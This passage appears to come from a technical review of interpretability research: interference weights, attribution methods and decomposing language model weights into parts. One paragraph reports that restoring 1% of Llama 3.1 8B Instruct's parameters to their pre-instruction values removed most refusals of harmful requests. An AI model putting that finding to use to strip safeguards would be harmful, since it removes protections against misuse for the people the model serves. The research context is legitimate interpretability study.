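In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied a larger network of the same kind, with 100 features passing through 20 numbers. They removed each virtual weight in turn and measured how the loss changed. Removing a real connection raises the loss, while removing interference lowers it or leaves it about the same. They also trained a second network from a different random starting point. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A stricter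 definition of interference would compare each weight with the value it would have if the network had room to keep its features apart.

In that network, real connections were mostly larger than interference. A harder version passed 128 features through 16 numbers and had sparse connections between different features. It produced interference weights as large as real ones, so ignoring small weights isn't enough to remove the interference. Testing every weight isn't practical for a large model either, since ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs.

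Olah and colleagues say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. An edge appears in a graph only if its source is active on the prompt, so the graph leaves out connections between features that never occur together. Olah and colleagues also suggest that interference may be the fundamental bottleneck for describing whole models.

Whether a description should leave out interference is debatable. Olah and colleagues call it essentially noise and think people concerned with a model's goals can probably ignore it, though they aren't fully convinced. But interference weights affect the output, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. An auditor worried about deliberate attacks would want to know about these weights. Which weights count as interference also depends on the data, since a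 connection that does nothing on ordinary text may matter on unusual text. A filtered table of virtual weights is therefore a dataset-based description, even though its entries come from the weights.

### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for its MLP layer and computed every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million weights, more than a hundred times the model's parameter count.

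One of these weights connects the token "IN" to the output "utions". It is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The example is convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, so the problem can't come from a badly chosen feature.

Large weights can also mislead when other weights cancel them. One feature in the model is strongly active only on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but a second set of position weights, which runs through attention, almost exactly cancels them, so a token's position has little net effect. The weight from the line break itself is small. The feature relies on attention to detect code, and strong negative weights from other blank-space tokens stop it from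 responding to them. For another feature, which responds to Chinese text, the largest weights did point to sensible next tokens.

Turner and colleagues rated each virtual weight by its estimated effect on the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 7% on average, but left about 50 million virtual weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the model. When they kept only 1%, roughly as many as the model has parameters, performance fell badly.

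Ranking the weights better probably wouldn't help enough. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights reduced the loss at least slightly. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.4%, about 8 million weights, provide 90% of the total benefit, but finding them would require a computationally demanding test of every weight. They conclude that a short description requires both removing interference and choosing better features. If a one-layer model is this hard to summarise, a table of virtual weights for a large model seems unlikely to be readable, however well someone filters it.

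### Matryoshka attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, propose learning which weights or other parts of a network matter. The method gives each part a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the network works as well as possible with only its highest-scoring parts. At every step it draws a random number k, the number of parts to keep, and multiplies each part by

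σ(score + c),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. It chooses the constant c so that the multipliers add up to k. For example, with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the multipliers are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. Because k keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for every size of selection. The smaller selections fit inside the larger ones, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

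To test Matryoshka attribution on interference, the researchers rebuilt the harder toy network, with one change to make its behaviour reproducible. They compared the method with four low-compute rules suggested by Olah and colleagues, such as ranking weights by size or by how often both of the features they connect are active. Matryoshka attribution did much better than all four. Keeping only its top-ranked weights even brought the loss below that of the full network, because it had ranked the harmful weights last. But a version of Integrated Gradients was better at recovering the true connections, a goal that is related to choosing weights that give a low loss but separate from it.

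The result shows that filtering can work where the right answer is known, but this toy network has only 128 × 128 = 16,384 virtual weights, so it doesn't show that filtering works at the scale of a real model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but ranked rows of the model's weights instead of connections between features. Restoring 1% of the parameters to their values before instruction training removed most of the model's refusals of harmful requests, while its score on a mathematics test fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. This locates a behaviour in the weights across many prompts, but doesn't explain how those weights produce a refusal.

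They also argue that the impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to their method, because its scores are not complete and it trains directly on the quantity the user cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. But the scores can only be used to answer the question the user trained them on.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Instead of learning features first and then connecting them, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each table of weights as a sum of very simple tables:

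W ≈ U1V1ᵀ + U2V2ᵀ + … + UCVCᵀ.

Each term is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix that measures how far the layer's input points in the direction V and writes that amount in the direction U. There can be more subcomponents than the layer's weight matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method handle superposition.

Many different sums give the same W, so training looks for one with these properties:

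- The subcomponents add up to the original weights. An extra term holds whatever is left over, and a penalty keeps it small.
- As few subcomponents as possible are necessary on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly, leaves the model's output almost unchanged.
- Each subcomponent is simple. Being rank-one helps, and a further penalty discourages subcomponents that are necessary on many inputs.

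A helper network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a number m between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A necessary subcomponent (g = 1) has to stay at full strength, while an unnecessary one (g = 0) can take any strength from 0 to 1. There are too many combinations of strengths to try them all, so the method draws some at random and uses an adversarial search to find others that change the output as much as possible.

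In the running example, |x1 − x2|, the first-layer weights have rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This matrix is rank-one, so a single subcomponent could hold all of it, but that subcomponent would be necessary on every input where x1 and x2 differ. Another solution gives each row its own subcomponent. When x1 is larger, the second unit outputs 0, and weakening or removing its row doesn't change that, so only the first row is necessary. The reverse holds when x2 is larger.

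Both solutions use one subcomponent per input, so training distinguishes them by the penalty on frequent use. This penalty multiplies the number of inputs n on which a subcomponent is necessary by log2(1 + n). With eight inputs, four on each side of the diagonal, the average penalty per input is log2(9) ≈ 3.2 for the single subcomponent and log2(5) ≈ 2.3 for the pair. Training therefore favours the pair, which separates the network's two cases.

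### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers, which hold more than half of the parameters. The method used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. Keeping only those raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The drop in accuracy is substantial, although the test simplified every decomposed layer at once.

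The number of subcomponents seems to reflect the model more than the researchers' settings. When they made between half and four times as many subcomponents available, VPD still used about 6,500 to 7,000, by the measure in that test. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they had room for, much as larger sparse autoencoders split features into narrower ones. VPD's requirement about removal explains the difference, because if VPD split one mechanism into many narrow copies, switching several of them on together would distort the output.

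VPD can also describe attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and attends most where they match. Bushnaq and colleagues computed how strongly each query subcomponent interacts with each key subcomponent at a given distance. The calculation uses the weights and, from data, only the usual sign of each subcomponent's activity. One pair interacted strongly at short distances in several heads, and removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. This is close to a prompt-independent description of one mechanism, although the subcomponents come from training on data.

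In another test, the researchers chose one subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it writes in to make the model complete emoticons with "o", as in ":o". The edit worked across many texts. Training a small add-on to the weights with 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects, but with only 10 examples the add-on disturbed the model's predictions on general text more than the edit did. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favourable case. The result is still useful evidence because a description of one part of the weights led to a correct prediction about new prompts.

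### Do these explanations add up?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explanations built from their subcomponents can be combined. If S1 is the set of subcomponents necessary for one input and S2 the set necessary for another, then anything in S2 that isn't in S1 is unnecessary for the first input, and leaving it switched on should not change the output. The same holds for the second input, so the union of S1 and S2 should give the right output for both. Adding more inputs one at a time would eventually describe the whole model.

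This works in the running example, where averaging failed because the formulas for the two halves of the square cancel. The two rows of weights add up to the original layer, and the ReLUs select the right row for each input.

The argument depends on testing all combinations of removals. Otherwise, a decomposition could have one component per training example, each giving the correct output for that example alone. This lookup table would reproduce every output in the training data without describing how the model works. Switching on several components at once would reveal the problem. Two parts that cancel each other could also look unnecessary if the method only removed them together.

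An experiment with the sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows why it matters to test different combinations of subcomponents. After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of subcomponents that would keep this prediction, without testing other combinations, and found six. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and the others respond to the verb. On their own, the six give "her" a probability of 0.895. But when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six don't include the parts that suppress competing predictions.

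A search that included adversarial tests kept 150 subcomponents, with a probability under attack of 0.443. When the sentence was about a prince instead, the search kept 160, including 95 of the original 150 at the same token. The explanations for these two prompts, which differ by one word, share many subcomponents, but each is too long to grasp at a glance. The six-part explanation would have been more satisfying to read but much less faithful.

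The decomposition only partly meets its own requirement. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of output probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 steps to find a damaging combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough to combine explanations, and they say that requiring complete robustness may be too strict, because an adversary can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice. That seems right, since combining explanations only requires their unions to work. Testing large unions directly would therefore be more informative than testing the worst case.

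More fundamentally, knowing which parts are necessary doesn't explain how they interact. Bushnaq and colleagues measure one subcomponent's influence on another as a slope at one prompt, multiplied by the first subcomponent's activity and by how necessary it is. They acknowledge that this local measure can underestimate an influence that has levelled off, as gradients do for the saturated network. Nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph of these influences without running the model. The unions therefore combine lists of parts but don't give general rules for how those parts work together. Early results suggest that the interactions in MLP layers may be simpler than they could have been, but the researchers leave a full account to later work.

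Other researchers question whether the weights are a sum of separate parts. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that has to double two features that share one dimension but point in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so one part implements two mechanisms. Turner and colleagues add that connections between the subcomponents of different layers also pass through the crowded residual stream, so they will have their own interference.

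### Training models with fewer connections

The last approach is to train a model to have few connections. Gao and colleagues train transformers in which most of the weights are zero, then search for the smallest circuit that performs a given task. Turner and colleagues review this work and report that sparser models are easier to interpret but less capable, and that making the models larger improves the trade-off. As with bilinear layers, the resulting circuits describe the new sparse models, not the dense models already in use.

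Each circuit is also specific to a task, so it covers more than one prompt but less than the whole model. When Drori repeated the work, the circuits were small and easy to interpret, but some did not match how the model computed its answers. Drori therefore warns against judging such circuits only by their size and task performance, a test that the six subcomponents for "her" would also have passed.
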